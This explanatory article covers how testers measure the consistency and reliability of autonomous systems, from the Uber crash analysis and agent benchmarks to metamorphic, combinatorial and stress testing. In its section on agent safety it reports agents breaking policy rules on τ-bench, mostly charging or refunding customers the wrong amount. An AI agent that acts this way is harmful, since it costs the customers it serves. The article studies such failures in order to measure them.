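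The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, under a feature called action suppression, so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the driver grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman.

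The lost tracking history probably mattered more than the delay, which is the best-known detail of the crash, because the software had already wasted more than four seconds when the delay began. By then the car was about 22 metres from the woman and needed at least 27 metres to stop at the maximum deceleration Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared. A rough calculation shows that, without the delay, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph if it had reached that deceleration instantly. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the impact speed would have been roughly 30 to 35 mph.

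Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber's setup switched off in autonomous mode. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

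The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and its failure to guard against complacency. The driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in the fleet's records involved hitting a pedestrian. That record may have led both the driver and Uber to think the car was safer than it was.

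### Braking without cause

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because needless hard braking can cause rear-end crashes. In 25 of those 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of the 25 followed needless braking, so the figure doesn't show how often such braking led to a crash.

After the fatal crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. The company reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms, which suggests that the delay had reduced safety for little benefit. But by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash. A car at 25 mph can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so its software can check a suspected hazard for longer before it has to brake. The delay might have prevented more false alarms at the old speed.

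Uber also had options between full braking and none. For example, the software could have started braking gently while it checked the hazard. This would have reduced the jolt from a false alarm and the severity of a real emergency.

Waymo's rule about priority vehicles, the question to the remote assistant and Uber's delay all help prevent unnecessary stops. They are necessary, but each can also cancel or postpone a correct stop. Testers looking for missed responses should therefore examine every rule that lets a car continue.

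### Why incident reports don't give a failure rate

Investigators can establish how a system fails from a single well-recorded case. The NTSB could compare the Uber software's label with its predicted path at each moment, and knew how the software was designed to handle a change of label. The crash was enough to show that every Uber car running this software had the same fault, which 50,000 trips without a similar crash could not have disproved.

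Waymo's account of its August fault deserves a little more caution because the company investigated itself. The account is detailed and admits a defect, which makes it more credible. But if NHTSA finds that cars with the fix still set off for the same reason, either the explanation or the repair was incomplete.

Incident counts are much harder to interpret than mechanisms. Waymo's count of 12 citations includes only those it had linked to the August fault. The Austin district counted 19 violations it had documented, whatever their cause. NHTSA's query lists eight traffic citations from the district, according to Bot Mutiny. These figures can all be accurate, but none is the number of times a Waymo car failed to stop for a school bus.

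The counts also depend on who was monitoring the cars. Through its own monitoring, Waymo discovered the first failure that it traced to the fault, and police had issued no citation for it. Austin's bus cameras recorded violations that might have gone unnoticed in a city without them, so a high count there may partly reflect better detection. NHTSA had one media report when it opened its first investigation, but it judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

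Changes over time are just as hard to interpret without the number of encounters. Cars that fail 20 times in each of two school terms have not improved if they met 20,000 stopped buses in each term. If they met 20,000 in the first term and 100,000 in the second, their failure rate has fallen by four fifths. A useful comparison for the November fix would give the number of encounters and failures for each software version and count failures caused by remote assistants separately.

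## How consistent are AI agents, and how is this measured?

Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. In the final version of their study, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, they report that agents became much more accurate over that period but only slightly more reliable.

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA. People usually find GAIA questions easy, but answering them may require browsing the web, reading files or running code. The second set was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the first section. The researchers left out the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them.

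According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In separate tests, the researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, made tool calls fail with probability 0.2, and changed the format of data and tools. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers and had a language model search the records for broken rules. They grouped the results into four dimensions.

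| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take the same steps and cost the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when wording, tools or formats change |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the worst breaches are |

### Outcome consistency

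In this study, "consistency" means only that repeated runs turn out the same way, whether or not the result is right. For a task with success rate p, the score for outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Dividing the variance by 1/4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

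A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. A task that never succeeds scores 1, the same as one that always does. System A from the first section would score 0.64 and system B would score 1.

The researchers don't know p, the agent's true probability of success, so they use the share of successes they observed, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, its true score is 0. But five runs cannot split evenly, and the closest split, three to two, scores 0.04. A four-to-one split scores 0.36 and five identical results score 1. These outcomes have probabilities of 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%, so the average score is 0.2.

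| True success rate | True score | Average score from five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

If the true score is c, the average observed score with K runs is c + (1 − c)/K. A coin flip, which has a true score of 0, would average 0.33 with three runs. Because the average depends on K, scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable.

Scores from the first preprint cannot be compared with later ones either. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, the original formula gave zero to every task on which an agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others. If an agent succeeded in four runs out of five, the formula divided an estimated variance of 0.20 by 0.16 and subtracted the result from 1 to get −0.25, which the software raised to 0. An agent that succeeded in three runs out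 of five also got 0. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the researchers corrected it in the final version.

### A weak model can score as well as a strong one

Outcome consistency reveals little by itself, as two agents on τ-bench show. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model has an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. In the university's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the older, smaller model has an accuracy of only 20.5% but an outcome consistency of 0.761.

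These numbers fit three runs of each task, not the five the paper describes. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 and any other task scores 1, so one can roughly work out from the averages how each model did on the 26 tasks.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on every run | 12 or 13 | 1 to 3 |
| Solved on some runs | 6 | 7 |
| Never solved | 7 or 8 | 16 to 18 |

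The difference between 0.795 and 0.761 comes from a single task. Claude 3 Haiku scores well on consistency mainly because it fails the same tasks every time, which does not help a customer who needs a refund.

An older measure, pass^k, separates the two models easily. On the figures above, GPT-5.2 has a pass^3 of 46% to 50% and Claude 3 Haiku has one of 4% to 12%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that when τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024, other well-known benchmarks for agents were reporting only single-run success rates under ideal conditions. Pass^k is closer to what users need because it rewards only correct responses. But it can't show whether a low score comes from tasks an agent never solves or tasks it solves only sometimes, so testers should report both measures.

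A fault in the test software can raise an agent's score for outcome consistency. Before the final version, the software that ran the GAIA agents lacked a component for reading Excel files, so the agents failed every task that included one. The corrected formula would have given each of those tasks a perfect consistency score of 1, because the outcome was always the same.

### Taking the same steps

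Two runs can reach the same result in different ways, and the order of steps sometimes matters. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks the stock before charging a customer's card on one run and charges the card first on another. Both runs may succeed, but if the second run stops after charging the card, the customer may have paid for an item that is out of stock.

The study compares every pair of runs of a task in two ways. The first looks only at how often each run used each type of action. If P and Q are the proportions in the two runs and M is their average, the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

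JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

In the first comparison, the difference between two runs is 0 if they have the same proportions of each type of action and 1 if they have no type of action in common. In the second, it is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. In both cases, the consistency score is 1 minus the average difference.

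Suppose one run goes "look up order, check stock, charge card" and another goes "look up order, charge card, check stock". Both runs contain the same actions in the same proportions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three steps, so the second score is 0.33.

Across the 15 agents on the tracker, the first score averages 0.84 and the second 0.70. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose the same kinds of action but vary the order, a pattern they call "what but not when". The gap between the scores doesn't establish this, because the two scales differ. If one run searches twice and then reads a file, while another searches once and then reads two files, they differ by a single action, but the first score falls to 0.92 and the second to 0.67. The sequence score can therefore be lower than the first score even when runs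 differ in which actions they take rather than their order.

Another score measures how consistently an agent uses resources such as time and money across runs. The score is e^(−x), where x is the average of each resource's standard deviation divided by its mean. GPT-5.2 scored 0.811 on τ-bench, which corresponds to a typical variation of about 21%. Resource use varied more on GAIA, where agents can spend very different amounts of time searching the web.

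### Reworded instructions and broken tools

Prompt robustness, the score for reworded instructions, is a ratio with a maximum of 1:

accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with the original instructions

GPT-5.2 scored 0.872 on τ-bench. If its accuracy with the original wording was the 60.3% given above, that score means its accuracy fell to about 53% with the new wording. Claude 3 Haiku scored a perfect 1.000, though its accuracy with the original wording was far lower.

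The ratio can miss real inconsistency. If an agent solved 13 of the 26 tasks with the original wording and only the other 13 with the new wording, it would score 1 even though every result had changed. The maximum causes the opposite error, showing inconsistency where there is none. When a change has no real effect, accuracy will still rise or fall a little by chance, and the formula counts the falls but not the rises.

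The researchers used the same kind of ratio for tool faults, such as timeouts and error messages. On the tracker, the average score across the 15 agents is 0.97 for faults and 0.86 for rewording. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but are still vulnerable to superficial changes in wording.

The comparison is less surprising once you look at how many faults reached the agents. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it tells the agent anything, and these retries work with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent therefore sees a fault on only

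0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of its calls. If a task takes ten calls, about 81% of runs contain no visible fault at all. A 3% loss of accuracy concentrated in the remaining 19% would mean that a visible fault ruins about one in six runs that would otherwise have succeeded. That is at least as damaging as rewording the instructions, which costs about one success in seven. The study shows that occasional faults do little harm overall, but not that agents handle a fault better than a new phrasing.

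Some of the rewordings may also have changed the tasks. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations, and the paper describes no check that they kept the original meaning, beyond instructions to preserve it. One published example replaces a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands with one about the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Other rewordings could make a task harder, and a lower score would then partly reflect the change in the task.

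Wording also affected several models more on GAIA than on τ-bench. A τ-bench agent has only a few valid ways to change a booking, so a slight misreading has a limited effect, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

### Can agents tell when they will fail?

An inconsistent agent is easier to work with if it can warn its user when it may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task.

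An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 70% confidence every time, and its user would still not know which results to check.

The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that an agent gives a higher rating to a task it solved than to one it failed. Guessing would give 0.5. Agents on the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75, and GPT-5.2 reached only 0.57 on τ-bench. On GAIA, discrimination has not noticeably improved, and it has worsened in some of the newest models.

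Safety improved more, with GPT-5.2 completing 95% of its τ-bench tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 36% for Claude 3 Haiku. The most common breach in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged these breaches, and the researchers list its possible unreliability as a limitation of the study.

### How small are the gains in reliability?

The overall reliability score appears to be a simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcome consistency is one of three equal parts of the consistency score, so it makes up a ninth of the total. An agent could therefore become much better at repeating its successes without its overall score rising much. The researchers report safety separately so that averaging doesn't hide rare but serious harm.

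Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench over the 24 months and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On the tracker, the lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. This makes the difference in reliability look tiny, but reliability started much closer to its maximum. The better agent eliminates 70% of the other's failures and 58% of its shortfall in reliability. So reliability does lag behind accuracy, though by less than the raw numbers suggest. (The two agents differ in rank, not necessarily in age, so the comparison illustrates the scale and doesn't measure the trend.)

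Outcome consistency scores are low for systems meant to work alone. They average 0.73 across the agents, which means two runs of the same task would have different outcomes roughly one time in five or six.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and therefore vary more between runs. That may be true, but the formula for outcome consistency may explain the finding more simply. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0.44 for an agent that solves 16.7% of its tasks and practically zero for one that solves half. The tracker's results fit this pattern. Its least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other 14, and the lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with an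 accuracy of 50.3%. To test their explanation, the researchers could compare small and large models only on tasks that both solve some of the time.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and different software could change the results. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, small differences between models mean little. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at their most accurate settings. Reasoning models don't allow this and ran at their default settings, so comparing the consistency of the two groups is not quite fair. The newest model in the study is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the results may not hold for later models.

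### Testing for perfect consistency

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, treat consistency as a hypothesis that a statistical test can reject. For each task, they compare runs on the original input with runs on altered versions and calculate the share of pairs with the same pass-or-fail outcome. Perfect consistency means that every pair agrees. With M tasks, the test statistic is

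T = √M × (average agreement − 1) / s

where s is the standard deviation of agreement between tasks. The test rejects perfect consistency if T is far enough below zero.

This sets a standard that almost any agent will fail. Suppose testers run 500 tasks twice and the outcomes differ on five of them. Agreement is 99%, but T is about −2.2, which rejects perfect consistency at the usual 5% level. The test adds little here, since a single disagreement already proves that an agent is not perfectly consistent. If there were no disagreements, s would be zero and T would be undefined. Testing whether agreement reaches a required level, such as 95%, would be more useful.

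Their second test asks a better question, which is whether altering the input changes an agent's steps by more than the usual variation between runs. It uses a score for how similar two sequences of actions are and calculates

similarity between original runs + similarity between altered runs − 2 × similarity between original and altered runs

If the alteration makes no difference, all three averages should be about equal and the result should be close to zero, so an agent can vary from run to run and still pass. If pairs of original runs and pairs of altered runs each average 0.8, but mixed pairs average only 0.6, the result is 0.4.

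Raj and colleagues tested two agents, GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex software and the open model Kimi-K2 in a system called OpenHands, on programming, database and function-calling tasks. When they changed only the wording of the instructions, agreement stayed between 0.75 and 0.90. Changing the task's environment could make results much worse. In one test, the agent had to fetch the description of a programming problem from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the instructions. Kimi-K2's agreement was then 0.605, and its accuracy was about 25%, with a wide margin of error.

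The worst failure came when a function-calling benchmark switched its data format from JSON to XML. Kimi-K2 produced malformed XML, and its accuracy fell to 0.1%, although the same function calls worked in JSON. When the original runs were included, agreement was 0.345. For the XML runs alone, Princeton's formula would give an outcome consistency of at least 0.996, because the agent failed almost every time. Testers who repeat only one version of a task would miss how badly the format change affected the agent.

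These results seem to contradict the Princeton study, in which agents coped well with changes to their environment and less well with rewording. The most likely reason is that the changes were not equally severe. Rabanser and colleagues mostly renamed fields and reformatted dates, and on τ-bench their software translated renamed parameters back before running a command. Raj and colleagues made agents fetch information from a new place or write in a different format. The two studies also used different models. Neither study shows that agents generally handle one kind of change better than another, because the result depends on how large the researchers make each change.

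Raj and colleagues also give more weight to differences late in a run, reasoning that early variation may just be harmless exploration. With this weighting, Codex's sequence score in the issue-tracker test rose from 0.584 to 0.736, because its runs differed mainly at the start. Those early differences may still be harmful, because small differences between an agent's runs can grow into large ones.

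### What the gap between two time horizons measures

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, summarises an agent's performance by the length of the tasks it can complete. It measures length by the time a skilled person needs and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, and the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long.

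If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, a user who wants it to succeed four times out of five, rather than half the time, has to give it tasks a fifth as long. The gap between the horizons is a limited measure of consistency, because the curve doesn't show which tasks the agent fails or whether it would fail them again.

Suppose one agent, like system A, has a success rate of 0.8 on every 24-minute task. Another, like system B, always solves the same 80% of those tasks and always fails the rest. If the agents differ in this way at every task length but have equal average success rates, they have the same curve and the same two horizons. On the 24-minute tasks, the first agent has an outcome consistency of 0.36 and a pass^5 of 33%, while the second has an outcome consistency of 1 and a pass^5 of 80%.

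Two sources of variation are mixed together here. For tasks of the same length with an average success rate m,

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between tasks

The first term on the right is variation between runs of the same task. The second is variation between tasks, which arises because some are harder for the agent than others, even though people need the same time for them. In the example, both agents have a total of 0.16, but all of it comes from variation between runs for the first agent and from variation between tasks for the second.

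If an agent never varied and the time humans take perfectly predicted which tasks it could do, its success rate would drop from 100% to zero at a single task length, and the two horizons would be equal. A gap between them can therefore appear because the agent is erratic or because human time is a poor guide to a task's difficulty for the agent. The gap could also narrow without any change in the agent if testers replaced some tasks with ones whose length matched that difficulty more closely. To separate these causes, testers have to run each task several times and publish the results for each one.

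## How do testers find the inputs that expose inconsistent behaviour?

Testers can't try every situation an autonomous system might meet, since even thirty yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion combinations. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) told the US Department of Defense that random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use. They recommended searching for the situations where the system has trouble.

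Testers also need a way to recognise a failure. That is easy if a robot has to stop for a person, but it is harder to say what the correct steering angle is on a particular bend, or how a customer-service agent should answer each of a million different messages.

### Comparing answers with each other

Metamorphic testing, proposed in 1998, lets testers find errors without knowing the correct answer for every input. They change an input in a known way and check whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Suppose an agent pays €40 when a customer asks for a refund, but nothing when the same request is worded differently. The tester may not know the right amount, but at least one of the answers must be wrong.

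Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes the procedure:

1. Choose a relation that should hold, such as "rewording a request doesn't change the refund".
2. Run the system on an existing input.
3. Change the input to fit the relation and run the system again.
4. Compare the outputs and report a violation if the relation doesn't hold.

Testers write the relation once and can then apply it to any number of inputs. For systems made of several agents, Terragni suggests checking that the order in which the agents run doesn't change the final answer when it shouldn't.

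### Working a fog test through to a verdict

An early and influential example is *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), which tested three neural networks that steer a car from camera pictures. One relation was that adding artificial fog should not change the steering much. To define "much", the researchers used this rule:

(human driver's angle − network's angle in fog)² ≤ λ × MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures, and λ is a number the testers choose. This version still needs one correct answer, the human driver's angle, for each original picture, but not a new one for each altered picture.

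A network called Chauffeur had an MSE of 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the maximum steering angle of 25 degrees. With λ = 5, the squared error can be up to 0.3. Taken at face value, this allows an error of almost 14 degrees. If the human drove straight ahead, the test reports a violation when the network turns 16 degrees in fog but not when it turns 10 degrees, although a 10-degree turn could easily take the car out of its lane.

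The number of reported violations depends strongly on λ. Across the three networks, the fog test produced 9,018 with λ = 1, 4,448 with λ = 5 and 2,801 with λ = 10. At λ = 5, fog, rain and the other changes together produced 6,339. The researchers checked these by hand and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms, though they call their check subjective.

One network, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog reports. It may simply handle fog badly, but it also works from the differences between three consecutive pictures, so fog that changes unnaturally from one picture to the next could disrupt its output more than real fog would.

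### How a bad relation raises a false alarm

*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn 110 traffic rules from Germany and California into relations. One relation was that a car should slow down when testers add a 50 km/h speed-limit sign. A car already travelling at 40 km/h that keeps its speed obeys the law but violates this relation. The relation has to apply only to cars travelling above 50 km/h, so the software selects suitable scenes before it adds the sign.

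A relation can also be right for one output and wrong for another. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the relation that a car should slow down when day changes to night. If testers required both speed and steering to stay the same in the dark, they would report cars that correctly slowed down as faulty.

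Liang and colleagues tested six research networks, not production cars. The networks violated the relations in 9% to 28% of the altered videos, compared with 5% to 16% for nine relations written by experts. The researchers asked 15 licensed drivers to judge 118 cases to see whether the violations were real.

| | Drivers saw a fault | Drivers saw no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
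| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

By the drivers' standard, a third of the reported violations were false alarms, and the relations missed almost two fifths of the faults. In one missed case, the car slowed for a red light but didn't stop, and the relation required only that it slow down. The drivers often disagreed with each other, so their judgement is an imperfect standard too.

### Wrong answers that agree

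A system can satisfy a relation while giving wrong answers both times. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often this happens by applying 36 relations to questions with known answers. They ran about 561,000 tests on three language models, including a version of GPT-4. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests. Of more than 900 violations checked by hand, about 62% were real faults. Many of the false alarms came from changes that altered the meaning, such as misspelling "capital" as "apitpul".

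In about 27% of tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, it was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore missed almost three quarters of the wrong original answers. Similarly, a robot that never stops for people carrying large boxes would pass a fog test, because it hits them with or without fog. To expose this fault, testers have to start with a person whom the robot handles correctly and add a large box.

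Cho and colleagues also reran about 99,000 failed tests, for a total of ten runs each. Only 28% failed every time. The researchers conclude that variation between runs is not a major concern, since 62% of the tests failed on most runs. That is reasonable if the aim is only to find faults, but testers who ran each test once would not have known that most of these failures were intermittent. Some of the tests that passed on the first run may also fail intermittently, but nobody reran them.

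A violation can also come from ordinary variation between runs rather than from the change in the input. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò et al., 2026) controls for this by including an unchanged copy of each problem among the altered versions. If an agent's refund differs in 10% of repeats with the same wording and 12% with a new wording, rewording has little effect. The study covers only 19 problems, so its ranking of models is weak evidence, but an unchanged copy is easy to add to any test.

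### Covering combinations of conditions

Some failures appear only when several conditions coincide. Suppose testers choose ten conditions that may be present or absent when the delivery robot meets a person. There are 1,024 combinations, but six tests can include every pair of values:

| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
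| Low sun | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Large box | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Dark clothing | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Dog nearby | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes |
| Passing van | – | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Wet leaves | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Slope | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Full load | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Weak signal | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |

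Each condition is present in three of the last five tests. Any two conditions therefore share at least one test, because three plus three is more than five. No two conditions are present in the same three tests, so each condition in a pair also appears without the other. Both are absent from test 1.

Testers call such a table a covering array. For larger problems, a program can build one in three steps:

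1. List every pair of values, which gives 180 pairs for ten two-valued conditions.
2. Add the test that covers the most pairs still missing from the table.
3. Repeat step 2 until no pair is missing.

The same method works for triples, and 13 tests can cover all 960 triples of values in this example.

If the robot fails whenever a person carries a large box in low sun, it will fail tests 2 and 3, so the testers will notice a problem. But six pairs of values could explain those failures, including rain with low sun and a large box with a strong signal. The testers then need to run more tests, changing one condition at a time.

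*TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes that most failures depend on only a few conditions. NIST's failure counts support this for conventional software, but it may not hold for a neural network.

A failure that needs four conditions can go undetected even by the 13 tests, which include at most 81% of the possible combinations of four values. The tests also miss failures that depend on a condition nobody listed, such as a person lying on the ground. If the tests with rain use only light rain, they miss failures in heavy rain. A robot that fails one time in ten under a particular combination also has a 90% chance of passing if that combination is tested only once.

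### Searching for the likeliest route to a failure

Covering arrays describe a situation by fixed settings, but many failures depend on how events unfold. Testers can search for these failures in a simulator. Random simulation is slow, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 encounters takes, on average, 10,000 simulated encounters to find.

Adaptive stress testing uses an algorithm to steer the simulation towards a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

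maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

Here s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is the disturbance the algorithm chooses, such as a sensor error, and E is the set of failures. The aim is to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. A search can work like this:

1. Reset the simulator to the starting situation.
2. Choose a disturbance, such as an error in the measured distance to a pedestrian.
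3. Advance the simulation one step and check whether the robot has hit anyone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is a collision or time runs out.
5. Score the run, giving more points for a collision and for probable disturbances.
6. Start again, favouring choices that led to high scores.

Suppose the robot hits a pedestrian if its errors over four readings add up to four standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, the relative probability of an error of z standard deviations is e^(−z²/2). A single error of four standard deviations, with the other three readings perfect, has a relative probability of e^(−8). Four errors of one standard deviation have a combined relative probability of e^(−2), about 400 times as high. The search should therefore find a small error that persists rather than one large error. Engineers who test only for large sensor errors could miss this failure.

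Researchers had used the method on an aircraft collision avoidance system before *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a simulated car with noisy sensors at a pedestrian crossing and found high-probability failures. But *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search tends to find collisions that no driver could avoid and to keep finding the same type. Unavoidable collisions, such as when a pedestrian steps out half a metre in front of a moving car, reveal little about how well the car drives. Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a larger and more varied set of failures.

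Detailed simulators also take a lot of computation to run. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) used a less detailed simulator to guide the search in a detailed one, and needed significantly fewer steps in the detailed one as a result.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that most current methods test one vehicle at a time, but that a few tools test several together to find collisions that single-vehicle tests miss. Testers of a delivery robot fleet should simulate two robots meeting on a narrow pavement, where each may wait for the other indefinitely.

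The number of failures a search finds is not a failure rate. If 50 of 1,000 guided runs end in a collision, that doesn't mean the robot hits 5% of pedestrians, because the algorithm was designed to cause collisions.

### Disabling parts on purpose

In fault injection, testers disable, delay or corrupt part of a system to see how the rest responds. They first write down the required response, which may differ from the usual one. A robot whose camera has failed can't be expected to recognise people, but it can stop and call for help. The testers then run the same encounter with and without the fault, check that the fault took effect, and vary its timing and length.

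Timing matters because many faults are harmless at most moments. Suppose a robot takes ten seconds to approach a person and has to see them at one particular moment to stop in time. A 0.3-second camera failure at a random time has a 3% chance of covering that moment. Testers who time the failure to cover it need one run instead of about 33.

Testers can find the longest delay a robot tolerates by repeatedly halving the range of possible delays. Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, normally stops 1.4 metres from a person and must stop at least one metre away. If its position data arrive 0.4 seconds late, it stops too close. Testers then try 0.2 seconds, which is safe, 0.3, which is too long, and 0.25, which is safe, so the limit lies between 0.25 and 0.3 seconds.

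Testers of software agents can make the agents' tools return errors. The Princeton team did this, but automatic retries hid most of the errors from the agents. Testers should therefore count only the errors that reach the agent.

The most revealing faults may be those with a misleading message. When a payment tool reports a timeout, for example, the payment may still have gone through. Testers should try both cases with the same message. An agent that always pays again will charge some customers twice, and one that never does will leave some orders unpaid. The agent can handle both cases correctly only if it checks the account before deciding whether to pay again.

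### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A coverage measure tells testers how much of something their tests have exercised. In a covering array, that is the share of pairs or triples of values. For a neural network, Tian and colleagues used neuron coverage:

neurons that at least one test activates / all neurons in the network

A neuron counted as active if its scaled output was above 0.2. For one part of Chauffeur, 100 ordinary pictures activated 46% of the neurons. Adding altered versions of those pictures raised this to 75%, and choosing combinations of changes that activated new neurons raised it to 88%.

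Part of the case for neuron coverage was its correlation with steering angle, which was 0.78 for one network but only about −0.1 for the other two. In any case, a test that makes a car steer differently doesn't necessarily make it steer wrongly.

The results for Rambo also give reason to doubt the measure. In Rambo's largest part, 100 ordinary pictures activated 97% of the neurons. By that measure, little was left to test, yet Rambo produced about three quarters of all the violations that Tian and colleagues reported. A neuron that is active on a clear picture can still contribute to a wrong answer in fog.

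*M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, cites later research showing that higher neuron coverage doesn't always mean finding more defects. It therefore judges sets of tests by the failures they expose on questions that the model answers correctly in their original form.

Coverage of combinations has a clearer meaning, but it depends on how testers define the conditions. Suppose they can alter a picture in five ways, each at four strengths, and can do the same to the accompanying text. That gives 20 versions of the picture and 20 of the text. If they treat picture version and text version as two conditions with 20 values each, covering every pair of values takes 400 tests. If they treat the type and strength of each change as separate conditions, 25 tests are enough. Both sets have 100% pair coverage, but the smaller one leaves out 375 of the 400 combinations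 of picture and text versions.

Coverage is therefore useful for finding gaps, since a pair that never occurs in the tests can't reveal a fault. High coverage is much weaker evidence that few faults remain.

### Failures that belong to the simulator

A failure in a simulator may not recur on the road, or even in the same simulator. Estimates of how often repeated simulations give different results vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests gave mixed results, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator, might give mixed results.

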